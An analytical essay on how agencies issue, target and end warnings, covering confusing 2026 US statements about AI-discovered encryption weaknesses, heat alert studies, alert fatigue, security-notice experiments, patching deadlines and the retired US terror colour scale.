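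"Broken" means something different to cryptographers than to most people. Cryptographers call a method broken if an attack takes much less work than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out. Breaking a 256-bit curve should take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. An attack that took 2<sup>100</sup> steps would be about 270 million times faster, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. Nobody outside the government and the companies knows whether the undisclosed attack is closer to that example or to something a rich state could run next year.

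### How there can be a hurry without an emergency

The joint statement and the NSA's advice are compatible because migration takes years. A presidential order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Attackers can also record encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

A rule devised by the mathematician Michele Mosca puts these facts together. Let *s* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *t* the number of years that migration will take, and *b* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Some data will be exposed if:

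*s* + *t* > *b*

Suppose an online shop's order records must stay secret for one year and its migration takes three years, while a hospital's records must stay secret for 30 years and its migration takes five. If the old encryption lasts another ten years (*b* = 10), the shop can wait six years before starting. The hospital is already 25 years late, because an attacker could record a patient's file today and read it in 2036. If a discovery cuts *b* to five, the shop can wait only one year. Both organisations then have good reason to hurry, even though nobody can read their data yet.

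The rule also explains why the NSA sounded more worried than many experts. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin writes that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't much care whether someone can read his Amazon purchases in 75 years. If *s* is 75 years, the NSA should hurry almost regardless of what the AI companies found.

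For digital signatures, which prove that a message or a software update is genuine, *s* is usually close to zero, because an attacker who learns to forge them later can't use that ability to break into a computer today. So organisations could put off replacing them, but Valsorda thinks they no longer can, since a break might come sooner than expected. Signatures are also harder to replace, because a system remains vulnerable as long as it accepts any of the old ones.

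According to Soghoian, Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the advisories and that migration was a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. The agencies could have made that distinction in the first paragraph of the joint statement.

### Why readers still saw a contradiction

In the joint statement of 2 December, "immediate" described the danger, while in the NSA's press release of the same date, "immediately" described what operators should do. The NSA had also called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". Neither text explained how the threat could be significant without being immediate. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not reconcile the two texts right away.

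Saying that a threat is not "immediate and widespread" is also ambiguous. Most people would take it to mean that the threat is neither, but Valsorda points out that it could be immediate without being widespread, for example if only a few organisations could afford the attack. The difference would matter a great deal to a bank that one of those organisations might target.

The two texts also had different audiences. Valsorda thinks the agencies wrote the joint statement for the general public and the other texts for specialists, but they posted them all on the same website on the same day. The NSA addressed its press release to national security systems but wrote in it that "organizations" must prioritise migration. A company with no classified data could reasonably have wondered whether this applied to it.

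Some headlines were more alarming than the official texts. One, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026), added that the agency had told "everyone" to drop compromised systems. The NSA hadn't described any protocol as broken, and it had addressed its advice mainly to a specialised group. The article itself was more careful and noted that no AI company had publicly announced such a breakthrough.

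Kobie (2026) wrote in *Confused by warnings?* that the government saw no immediate threat "but its own NSA disagrees". This can't be quite right, because the NSA was one of the three bodies that issued the joint statement. The mistake was understandable, since the two texts Kobie was comparing didn't mention each other. The headline and summary of Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, included both the call for speed and the absence of an immediate threat in fewer than 40 words, so lack of space is a poor reason for leaving either out.

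Cryptocurrency prices fell on 3 December. Security professionals seem to have been calmer. At a conference in Amsterdam that day, an IBM expert advised, "Don't panic. Build a plan. Execute the plan." But even this audience of specialists needed the agencies to tell them how fast to move. When a speaker asked who had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic curves, nobody raised a hand, according to The Straits Times' *'Don't panic': Cryptography experts urge action, not alarm, over AI warnings* (2026).

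### Whether to name the weak encryption

Soghoian's main complaint is that neither the joint statement nor NIST named an affected algorithm. Without that information, organisations can't tell which systems to replace first, and frightened managers may rush the whole replacement. He fears an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change can take important systems out of service during the work, so acting on a vague warning may do more harm than acting on a precise one.

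Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have had a reason to keep them secret. He has no evidence that it knew. But the suspicion alone reduces the value of its reassurances, because many cryptographers don't trust the agency.

The case for secrecy is that naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look. A foreign AI company could then use its own models to work on the problem. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods.

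Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She would have preferred people to wait for Anthropic's disclosure instead of speculating about it. She also finds the panel's launch ironic, because its founders wanted to provide measured advice but readers took its existence as a sign of catastrophe.

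Waiting worked fairly well for the lattice results. Anthropic gave the cryptographers two weeks, and the public got the claim and an independent assessment on the same day. The rumours were unpleasant but lasted only a few days. The undisclosed discoveries are a harder case, because nobody has announced when the waiting will end and the people being asked to wait quietly have already been told to hurry.

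Officials could name the affected algorithms and keep the method secret, much as software companies often name a faulty product before they explain how to exploit it. Naming them would have revealed less than usual here, because Valsorda published his inference on the same day as the NSA's guidance. If he is right, experts learned the secret within hours, while ordinary companies still didn't know it. If he is wrong, thousands of engineers may be starting with the wrong systems. Officials may still have had good reasons for leaving some doubt, since confirmation is more useful to an adversary than a guess, but they could at least have explained that the choice was deliberate.

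### Whether openness costs trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that telling people how uncertain figures were only slightly reduced their trust in the numbers and the source. The paper covers five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about topics such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty, and those who saw the statement noticed the uncertainty. Verbal statements caused most of the fall in trust, while numerical ranges did little harm. These results are relevant to officials, who may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less.

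Disclosing bad news may even increase trust. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues report experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read about a vaccine. Some read vague reassurance, while others read specific information that was either positive or negative. Specific negative information made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

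The lattice results were bad news of this kind because they concerned a weakness in the remedy officials were recommending. The panel reported the weakness, predicted that the attack would improve and still recommended migration. Some companies may have used this as an excuse to delay, just as some participants in the vaccine experiments became less willing to be vaccinated. But if the panel had offered only reassurance, it would have had little credibility left when someone improved the attack.

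The undisclosed discoveries are different because bad news about today's encryption is a reason to replace it, so openness should encourage the action that officials want. However, neither set of experiments tested how people react when an agency says it knows more than it will reveal. They might respect the honesty, or they might imagine something worse than the truth. An agency could test this in advance by showing managers invented warnings. Some would not mention the missing details, some would admit to withholding them, and some would also give a reason.

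### Remedies

In two days, US officials produced a joint statement, a press release, technical guidance and a NIST statement, and left readers to fit them together. One lead agency should have been responsible for a main text that the others linked to. The NSA was an awkward choice for civilian companies because it breaks codes and because its threshold for action is unusually low. CISA would have been a more natural lead, with NIST responsible for the technical advice.

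A lead agency shouldn't be the only one to speak, because a warning is more credible when different sources support it, and an agency with a monopoly on warnings could suppress a disagreement that recipients ought to know about. The lead agency should make sure that the different statements agree on the facts and that each makes clear who it is for and where there is real dispute.

The main text should also describe what officials are withholding, why, and when they will next report. An illustrative version for 2 December, which assumes that an independent panel had seen the evidence, might read:

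> AI companies have found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. We don't expect widespread attacks soon, but replacing encryption takes years, so planning should start now. Data that must stay secret for more than ten years should come first. The new post-quantum standards are not affected. These discoveries are unrelated to the research Anthropic published on Monday. We are not naming the weak methods yet because that would help attackers. An independent panel has seen the evidence and supports this advice. We will publish an update by 15 January.

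A sentence about the new standards and Anthropic's research would probably have prevented the most confusion. Anthropic and OpenAI published both facts on 5 December, and it is hard to see how either would have helped an attacker on 2 December. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, so the agencies may have run out of time to agree on the wording. Officials who have known about a problem for months can draft the text in advance.

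An independent panel could address the distrust that better wording can't remove. Its members would see the secret evidence and publish a short verdict on whether the weakness is real, who should act first and whether officials have a good reason for withholding the details. Readers would still have to trust the panel, but its members would have no stake in breaking codes or selling AI models. They should also publish any disagreements among themselves.

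The Cryptography Incident Review Group already has some of what this would need. Its members are respected, come from several countries and serve in a personal capacity. But its assessment of 30 November covers only the published results, and Otto reports that its website didn't explain how it chooses cases, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. It should settle those rules during a quiet period. If it had started work six months earlier, with a routine first report on an old weakness, its website would have caused much less excitement on the last weekend of November.

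The US government may be moving in the other direction. According to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic research, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements. Clearances might make officials more willing to show evidence to outsiders, but they would also let the government decide which outsiders see it. If the NSA could cut off a panel's access to the evidence at any time, the panel would do little to reassure people who distrust the NSA.

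## What makes recipients act

A company may believe a clear warning from agencies that all agree and still leave its software unpatched. The staff who read the warning may not have time to act on it or know how, and perhaps nobody checks whether they did. Heat waves are useful for studying this gap between belief and action because people seldom have reason to doubt a forecast of hot weather and researchers can count the deaths that follow.

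### Heat alerts with and without a plan

*Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality* (Weinberger et al., 2018) compared deaths on days with and without a heat alert in 20 US cities from 2001 to 2006. Because forecasts are imperfect, one day may have had an alert when an equally hot day did not. *Evaluations of heat action plans for reducing the health impacts* calls this a natural experiment, in which forecasters' errors determine which days get an alert.

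Across the 20 cities, death rates were 0.5% lower on days with an alert. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.8% lower to 1.9% higher, so the alerts may have had no effect. Only Philadelphia had a statistically significant fall, with death rates 4.4% lower on alert days. That would mean about 45 lives saved a year if the alerts were the cause.

Philadelphia does more than most cities when an alert arrives. *Strategies to Reduce the Harmful Effects of Extreme Heat Events* reports that forecasters give a city official early notice, so the agency for older residents can staff a telephone heat line and the fire department can prepare. But the city wrote its heat plan in about 2008, after the period that Weinberger and colleagues studied, and it isn't clear how much of this was in place earlier. Philadelphia's result could also be luck, because even if alerts had no effect anywhere, there would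 be roughly a 40% chance that at least one of 20 cities would show a significant fall.

Montreal has a clearer starting date. In 2004 its health department began a plan that takes effect whenever the temperature passes 30°C. Health workers telephone or visit patients at home, hand out water, and move vulnerable people to air-conditioned shelters. At higher levels, public pools stay open longer. Benmarhnia, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *A Difference-in-Differences Approach to Assess the Effect of a Heat Action Plan*, compared the four summers before the plan with the first four summers under it:

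| | 2000–2003 | 2004–2007 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average deaths on hot days | 44 | 39 | −5 |
| Average deaths on other summer days | 39 | 36 | −3 |

Deaths fell by three on ordinary days, when the plan wasn't active. Hot days would presumably have improved by about as much without the plan, which leaves a drop of about two deaths to attribute to it. After adjusting for the month, week and day, Benmarhnia and colleagues estimated that the plan prevented 2.52 deaths per hot day. The confidence interval just includes zero, running from 5.38 deaths prevented to 0.34 deaths added. With nine hot days in an average summer, the estimate amounts to about 23 deaths prevented a year. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the plan had begun in 2000 or 2002, they found no comparable improvement, which makes a coincidence less likely.

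The heat plan seems to have helped most where people were least able to protect themselves. It narrowed the gap in deaths between older and younger residents by 2.44 per hot day, and the gap between the least and most educated neighbourhoods by 2.48. Neither interval includes zero. A frail person in a hot flat can believe a forecast and still have no way to cool down, but a nurse who calls can arrange a trip to a shelter. However, these groups also had more heat deaths to prevent, so any effective measure might have helped them most.

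The contrast between the two studies is weaker than it looks. Montreal's estimated reduction of 2.52 deaths is about 6% of all deaths on a hot day, with an interval from a 12% fall to a 1% rise. This interval overlaps with the American one, so the true effects could be the same.

*The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe* (Urban, Huber and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, complicates the contrast further. The researchers analysed 102 places in 14 countries between 1990 and 2019, allowing for regional trends in how deadly heat was. They estimated that heat plans prevented 25% of the deaths that extreme heat would otherwise have caused, or 15% excluding the disastrous summer of 2003. They expected detailed plans to save more lives than alerts alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sweden, Finland, Czechia and Poland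 had alert systems with no follow-up actions, and the researchers could not show that people there benefited less.

One reason, Urban and colleagues suggest, is that they scored national plans on paper and couldn't check what each city did. Some hospitals and families may also respond to a bare alert without anyone telling them to. The European figure is compatible with the American one because it is a share of heat deaths, not all deaths. If heat causes a tenth of the deaths on very hot days, preventing a quarter of those heat deaths reduces all deaths on those days by 2.5%, which is just inside the interval Weinberger and colleagues reported.

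It is also hard to tell which parts of a plan are effective. Kristie Ebi, a health researcher, told Seltenrich (2016), in *Montreal’s Strategy for Hot Days*, that few heat plans are designed to make this easy to find out. The choice of outcome can mislead too. In *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization*, Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues (2026) found 36% more heat-related visits to two San Diego emergency departments on days with a heat warning than on equally hot days without one. The warnings may have prompted sick people to get help, which would be a success. Or forecasters may have issued them on days that were dangerous in ways the daily maximum temperature doesn't capture, such as days after a hot night. A cyber agency faces the same problem when reports of break-ins rise after a warning, because some victims will have found the intruders only by checking in response to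 it.

The heat studies therefore moderately support the idea that an alert works better when someone has a job to do as soon as it arrives. They don't show that an alert alone is useless.

### Alert fatigue

People who could act on a warning may miss it because they get too many. This is called alert fatigue. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it can occur even if every warning is correct.

Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, studied 528 doctors, pharmacists, vets and other health workers in King County, Washington. They randomly assigned participants to get occasional health messages by email, fax or text, or to get none. Interviewers telephoned five to ten days after each message and asked what it was about. The researchers also counted how many other messages each person received from the local health department.

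Each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering the study's message by 41% (confidence interval 13% to 61%). If 75% of people would normally remember a message, one more message per week would reduce that to 64%. Many memories were also unreliable: 28% of those who recognised the right topic after a prompt also "remembered" a message that nobody had sent.

The trial randomised how people got the message but not how many others they received, so it is weaker evidence about fatigue than a trial would usually be. Fewer than a quarter of participants subscribed to the health department's mailing lists, and only they got the extra messages. Subscribers may have been keener than their colleagues, in which case the true effect of volume is larger. They may also have subscribed to many other lists, in which case part of the effect came from other senders' messages. A pharmacist could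 also follow a message's instructions on Monday and forget it by the following Wednesday, so forgetting a message doesn't show a failure to act on it.

Baseman and colleagues cite more worrying figures from hospital software. Doctors dismissed more than 90% of its drug-safety warnings without looking at them, and pharmacists overrode a third of the warnings about life-threatening drug combinations. Both groups had the skill and professional duty to act, and the warnings appeared as they were making the decision.

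AI is likely to increase the number of cyber warnings, because it helps people find software flaws faster. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported that governments and firms were rushing to fix critical flaws that an OpenAI model had helped find in a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Each such discovery can lead to alerts from the software's maker, several national agencies and many security companies. An agency can limit the repetition by issuing its own alert only when it has something to add.

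### Warnings addressed to one organisation

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency, also runs its cyber security centre. In the year to June 2026, it sent Australian organisations more than 4,400 notifications of possible malicious activity, almost 80% more than the year before. Most organisations probably received none of them, so the increase may not have caused much fatigue. The notifications went to particular organisations, whereas Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, appealed to people in general when the figures came out, urging them to update their computers and "harden their systems".

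*Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 2,200 of the year's warnings were individual, and more than half of those used secret intelligence that the agency had declassified for the purpose. The rest were collective notices to more than 2,100 organisations. The total appears to count recipients. If so, one mailing in May, to 340 organisations that might have had flawed web-hosting software, made up about 8% of the year's figure, and a few large mailings could account for much of the growth.

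The 80% rise is also hard to reconcile with earlier figures. Cyber Daily reported a total of more than 1,700 for 2024–25, and an increase from 1,700 to 4,400 would be about 160%. An 80% rise implies a starting point near 2,450, so the agency presumably changed how it counts. The figure is an imperfect measure of the threat, since it also depends on how much the agency can see and how willing it is to tell people.

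The May mailing led to more than 60 confirmed incidents, so over one in six of the organisations that got it had a real problem. Across all the year's notices, victims identified more than 360 incidents, or about 8 per 100 notifications. Notices after which recipients found nothing weren't necessarily false alarms, because many were meant to arrive before any attack. The agency most needs to know how many recipients acted, but it doesn't publish that number.

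Even a personal warning can fail if it arrives too late or the recipient doubts who sent it. Britain's NCSC said in 2023 that some organisations mistook its calls for a scam, and some of its warnings arrived after attackers had deployed ransomware. It warned only about 2% of the organisations it detected under attack. The Australian agency now gives recipients a reference number they can quote to its public hotline to check that a warning is genuine. This is cheap, and it will matter more as AI makes it easier to fake calls from officials.

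Some warnings don't need a human reader. By mid-2025 the Australian agency's sharing platform had sent its partners nearly three million technical traces of attacks, such as suspicious network addresses. Software can check these against a company's records and alert a person only when it finds a match. People can then save their attention for the notices that require a decision, provided the software doesn't produce too many false matches.

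### Experiments with security notices

Researchers have tested direct notices since at least 2014, when the Heartbleed flaw allowed attackers to read the memory of many web servers. News of the flaw spread around the world, yet patching levelled off after two weeks. Researchers then notified the administrators of more than 500,000 unpatched systems. In a talk to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, they reported that this raised the patching rate by nearly 50% in relative terms, so if 20% of administrators would have patched anyway, almost 30% did so after a notice. Many of them had surely heard of Heartbleed already, but they learned from the notice that one of their own machines still had the flaw.

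In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) contacted thousands of parties to find out which features of a notice make the most difference. Another experiment that year showed how much depends on delivery. Only 5.8% of its 35,832 reports about flawed websites reached someone who read them. About 40% of the reports that owners read led to a fix, or about 2 in every 100 sent. Three-quarters of the sites were still open to attack a month later. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still treats finding reliable contact details as a central obstacle to notifying people on a large scale.

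Later trials got much better results. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), researchers wrote to the owners of websites that broke European privacy law. They varied the sender, the medium and whether the message mentioned the law and possible fines, and they offered a free tool to check the site. Within two months, 56.6% of notified owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of a control group that got no message. The share who fixed it ranged from 33.9% for the least successful version of the notice to 76.3% for the most successful.

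The sender mattered a little. Messages from university lawyers led to a fix in 59.7% of cases, compared with 56.1% for a private citizen and 54.0% for computer scientists. Reminders also helped. Among owners who had ignored a letter from the lawyers that mentioned fines, 45% complied after a second message. Nearly half of all notified owners used the checking tool, which let them see the fault and later confirm the repair without trusting a stranger.

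*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) tested notices about security faults in websites and found that the repair rate was 12.4 percentage points higher with paper letters than with emails. If a letter costs 2 to print and post, each additional repair costs about 16. That is cheap, but the post takes days, so an agency with an urgent warning should send an email first and a letter afterwards.

In the same trial, describing possible attacks didn't help overall. Recipients fixed 45.3% of faults after a message with an attack scenario and 52.0% after a plainer one. One type of fault accounted for most of the difference, and the scenario seemed to help with the others, so the result may be due to chance.

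An agency can also send warnings through intermediaries. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes notices about a flaw that let outsiders change the records of some nameservers, the computers that direct internet users to the right website. The researchers contacted 168 national response teams, which handle security incidents in their own countries, and linked to a web page where each team could compare its progress with the others'. About 2% of the teams replied that acting on the flaw was outside their mandate.

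| Experiment | Fixed after a notice | Fixed without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* | 56.6% | 9.2% |
| *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, plain message | 52.0% | 4.3% |
| *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, message with attack scenario | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| *Don't Get Hijacked*, nameservers | 53.6% | No control group |

The nameserver campaign also fixed 98.0% of the affected domains, or website addresses, although almost half the nameservers were still vulnerable. One nameserver can serve many domains, so the operators who acted must have run the nameservers that served most of the affected domains. An agency that wants to limit total harm should look at the share of domains fixed, and one that wants to know whether its notices work should look at the share of nameservers fixed. Without a control group, neither figure shows how much would have improved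 anyway.

Each of these notices concerned a specific fault that the recipient really had and that most recipients could fix quickly, yet about half did nothing. A written request for every company to prepare for more capable AI lacks those advantages, so expecting half its recipients to respond would be optimistic.

### From advice to obligation

CISA adds software flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue when it has evidence that attackers are using them, so a company can skip thousands of flaws that are dangerous only in theory. Some of the listed flaws are old, such as one in an Oracle product that CISA added on 1 June 2026, although the flaw's identifier dates from 2024 (CISA, *US CERT Current Activity*, 2026).

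Federal civilian agencies must fix flaws listed in the catalogue by a deadline, while CISA "strongly urges" everyone else to fix them promptly. The advice alone has not been enough. CyberScoop reported that CISA officials, citing Verizon's annual data breach report, said organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, whereas some intruders in the FBI's November alert had needed only hours.

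These figures can't show how much a duty to act adds, because they cover organisations in general and don't compare federal agencies with the rest. The fall from 38% to 26% may also reflect a longer or harder list rather than less effort. A fair test would compare how quickly agencies and similar private organisations fixed the same flaws.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that sets patching deadlines by risk. According to Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, agencies have three days to patch a flaw if the affected system is exposed, attackers already exploit the flaw, they can automate the attack, and it gives them full control. The limit for the most urgent flaws was previously weeks. In return, agencies may put off patching flaws that pose little risk.

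Telling staff which flaws can wait may matter as much as telling them which are urgent, because it directly addresses alert fatigue. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. That agency may not be typical, and one with older systems could have far more urgent flaws.

Very short deadlines can also do harm, because an update that staff install in a hurry may crash the system it was meant to protect. Suppose this happens once in 50 rushed updates and costs 1 million each time, while tested updates never fail. Rushing then costs an average of 20,000 per update. If delay would mean a 10% chance of an attack that costs 5 million, waiting costs an average of 500,000, and the agency should hurry. For a flaw on an internal system with a 0.1% chance of the same attack, waiting costs an average of only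 5,000, so testing first is better. A rule requiring agencies to install every update within three days would make them worse off in the second case.

Nobody yet knows whether agencies will meet the new deadlines. The directive gave them 180 days to prepare, until 7 December 2026. CISA checked with some agencies beforehand whether the limit was feasible. When it reports results, it should publish both the share of deadlines that agencies met and the number of failures caused by rushed updates, because publishing only the first figure would encourage haste.

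In Australia, an obligation has worked better for some actions than for others. The government made its cyber partnership programme compulsory for most central departments and agencies in July 2024, and 99% had joined by the following June, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. The same bodies must also report significant cyber incidents, but Cyber Daily quotes the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) as saying that the share doing so "remained low". Joining a programme takes one decision, and anyone can check a list of members. Reporting an incident takes effort in the middle of a crisis, may embarrass the people responsible, and is easy to skip because outsiders don't know it happened. Some agencies may also have had few incidents that counted as significant. A duty to install an update would probably work better if an inspector could check compliance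 by scanning the system from outside.

Another way to create an obligation is to disconnect a vulnerable machine until its owner repairs it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied this kind of quarantine because ordinary notices had produced disappointing results. Quarantine gets people's attention, since a customer who loses internet access will soon contact the provider. But it could do serious harm if, for example, a clinic needs the machine to see patients' records. A provider that uses quarantine should leave essential services connected, give notice where it can, and have enough staff to answer calls.

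### What small organisations can do

A bank has a team that reads security alerts all day, while a dental practice may have a receptionist who forwards them to an outside technician. Threatening the practice with a fine for missing a three-day deadline wouldn't give it anyone to install the update, and some small firms have nothing to install because their supplier hasn't released a fix yet.

Recipients have to do most of the useful work before a warning arrives. A small organisation can turn on automatic updates and require a second login step, which the clinic in the cost-loss example did well to keep on permanently. It can also agree in writing that its IT supplier may install emergency fixes or disconnect a system without waiting for permission. Otherwise the technician may find the flaw on Friday evening and be unable to reach the owner until Monday. The owner should also keep the national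 agency's telephone number somewhere other than in an email, to check whether a warning is real.

Agencies can make this easier by contacting whoever controls the repair. If 1,000 small firms use 20 hosting companies, 20 phone calls may achieve more than 1,000 letters. The hosting companies have technicians and know their customers' addresses, which solves the contact problem that spoiled the early experiments. However, if one company refuses, 50 firms on average stay exposed, and one faulty update can break all 50 at once. It therefore makes more sense to impose a legal duty to patch quickly on hosting companies than on their customers, and to require the companies to try each update on a few systems first.

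An agency has to contact small organisations directly if they run their own equipment. The trials suggest sending a short notice about a fault the organisation has, with a free tool that checks for it and a reminder a month later. If an attack is under way, the reminder should follow within a day or two instead. If the only option is to disconnect the system, the agency should help a care home whose medication records are all online before a shop that can take orders by telephone for two days.

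## Lowering, ending and reviewing an alert

A shop that disconnects its ordering system after a warning can take orders by telephone for two days, but not for two months. An agency eventually has to tell the shop whether the danger has passed or will last, and agencies often find this harder than issuing the warning. If the danger will last, the shop needs a better way to take orders.

### Why levels rise more easily than they fall

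An official who lowers an alert level takes a personal risk, because if an attack follows, journalists and politicians will ask who decided that the danger was over. Few people complain if the level stays high and nothing happens, because thousands of organisations share the burden of staying alert and little of it falls on the agency.

The cost-loss rule gives a rough idea of the effect. The company in the earlier example should stop paying 2 million a week for protection once the weekly chance of an attack drops below 6.7%. Suppose the official would suffer 100 times as much from an attack just after lowering the level as from another week of complaints about keeping it high. The official will wait to lower the level until the chance drops below 1%. While the chance is between 1% and 6.7%, the company pays more for protection than it is worth, and the official has no reason to lower the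 level.

*Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007), a study of American terrorism alerts, mentions scholars who thought officials used alerts partly to protect themselves from blame. It also quotes Tom Ridge, the first US secretary of homeland security, who recalled that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the level on evidence he found unconvincing.

### The US colour scale, 2002 to 2011

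After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials issued repeated general warnings. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) describes an FBI warning that put 18,000 police agencies on high alert for over two months. A former official told Grossman that the public had no baseline for judging whether one week was more dangerous than the last. Ridge announced a five-colour scale on 12 March 2002 to provide that baseline. The measures in the table, taken from *Homeland Security Advisory System* (Reese, 2008), were compulsory only for federal agencies.

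| Level | Example of a measure | Use for the whole country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green (low) | Train staff | Never |
| Blue (guarded) | Review emergency procedures | Never |
| Yellow (elevated) | Watch critical sites more closely | The normal level from the first day |
| Orange (high) | Admit only essential staff to buildings | Five times, all before February 2004 |
| Red (severe) | Close public buildings | Never |

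Officials also used the scale for single industries. They raised the level to orange for finance in 2004 and for public transport in 2005. In August 2006 they raised it to red for flights from Britain, after British police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners.

The country never reached blue or green. One reason is that officials never published the evidence each level required, so nobody could argue that the country had met the conditions for blue. Shapiro and Cohen report that the designers had expected federal and local agencies to spend the first year working out what they would do at each level. The agencies had more pressing work and never did this planning.

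Orange alerts, in contrast, ended quickly. The three that federal auditors studied lasted 30, 10 and 19 days. Orange was expensive for people who could complain, such as the Phoenix police, who put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert. Yellow cost almost nothing extra, so nobody pushed to end it. The exception was aviation, which officials lowered from red to orange in 2006 and left there. The Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still listed all flights as orange in November 2010. By then the extra airport checks were presumably routine, so orange had become as cheap to maintain as yellow.

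Some changes in the alert level had little to do with the threat. In February 2003, according to Shapiro and Cohen, officials lowered the level from orange to yellow partly so that they could raise it again when the Iraq war began without going to red. After the London bombings of July 2005, they raised the level for public transport to orange, although the secretary said there was no specific, credible information about an attack in the United States. They lowered it a month later because there was no specific information.

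*Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that DHS had no written procedure for deciding when to raise or lower the threat level. Many of the federal agencies and states GAO surveyed said they had first heard about changes from the news. Most of the federal agencies said they always operated at high security, so an orange alert made little difference to them.

Recipients gradually stopped responding to alerts. Phoenix did not repeat its long shifts for later alerts, and Utah raised its own level for the first orange alert but not for the next ones. In a 2003 poll, 73% of Americans could name the current colour, but only 9% had changed their routines because of an alert. By August 2004, about 40% thought that politics at least partly explained increases in the level. Shapiro and Cohen cite research that found President Bush's approval rating rose by almost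 three points after major terrorism warnings. He benefited from the warnings, but this does not show that he ordered them for that reason.

In 2009 DHS asked a task force to review the scale, chaired by Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser, and William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), Townsend reported that the scale worked reasonably well for emergency services but poorly for the public, and that the task force was evenly divided on whether to keep colours. She also said that there was no real system for lowering the level once it had been raised. The task force discussed automatic lowering and wanted officials to explain to the public why any raised level should continue. Webster said that the burden should be on "those that want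 to keep it".

The task force also suggested cutting the five levels to three, with "guarded" as the lowest. Guarded would be yellow and would mean constant vigilance, according to Deseret News' *Cut terror alerts to 3 levels, panel says*. The country would therefore have reached the bottom of the scale without any change in the threat. The proposal was more honest than keeping two lower levels that nobody expected to use. Michael Chertoff, Ridge's successor, had said they were unlikely to be achieved.

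### Alerts that expire

DHS abandoned the colours in April 2011 and introduced the National Terrorism Advisory System. Under the new system, DHS would issue an alert only for a specific, credible threat, and would label it either "elevated" or "imminent". Each alert would lapse on a set date unless DHS extended it, which Salisbury University's *Homeland Security* calls a "sunset provision". Officials now have to take responsibility for keeping an alert in force, rather than for lowering the level as they did under the colour scale.

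DHS issued no alerts for four years, and Grossman called the system "silent since its inception". Officials did warn people in other ways, such as when the FBI and DHS sent warnings to religious organisations and other groups during unrest in Egypt and Libya (Zuckerman, 2012, *National Terrorism Threat Level*). Direct warnings like these may have served the recipients better than a national alert.

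The standard for an alert was so high that DHS added a weaker type of notice, the bulletin, in December 2015. A bulletin can describe general trends without a specific threat (Sacramento Ready, *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*). Bulletins also expire, but DHS renewed them so routinely that they became, in practice, as permanent as the old yellow level. In November 2022 it issued its seventh since January 2021, on the day the sixth was due to lapse. It issued the eighth in May 2023, and Seldin (2023), in *US Issues New Domestic Threat Warning*, described the country as "stuck" in a heightened threat environment.

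That bulletin lapsed in November 2023. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025) reports that the next one came 19 months later, on 22 June 2025, the day after the United States attacked Iran. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) was set to expire on 22 September, and DHS let it lapse. DHS used the system as intended here, issuing a warning for a specific reason and ending it on a set date.

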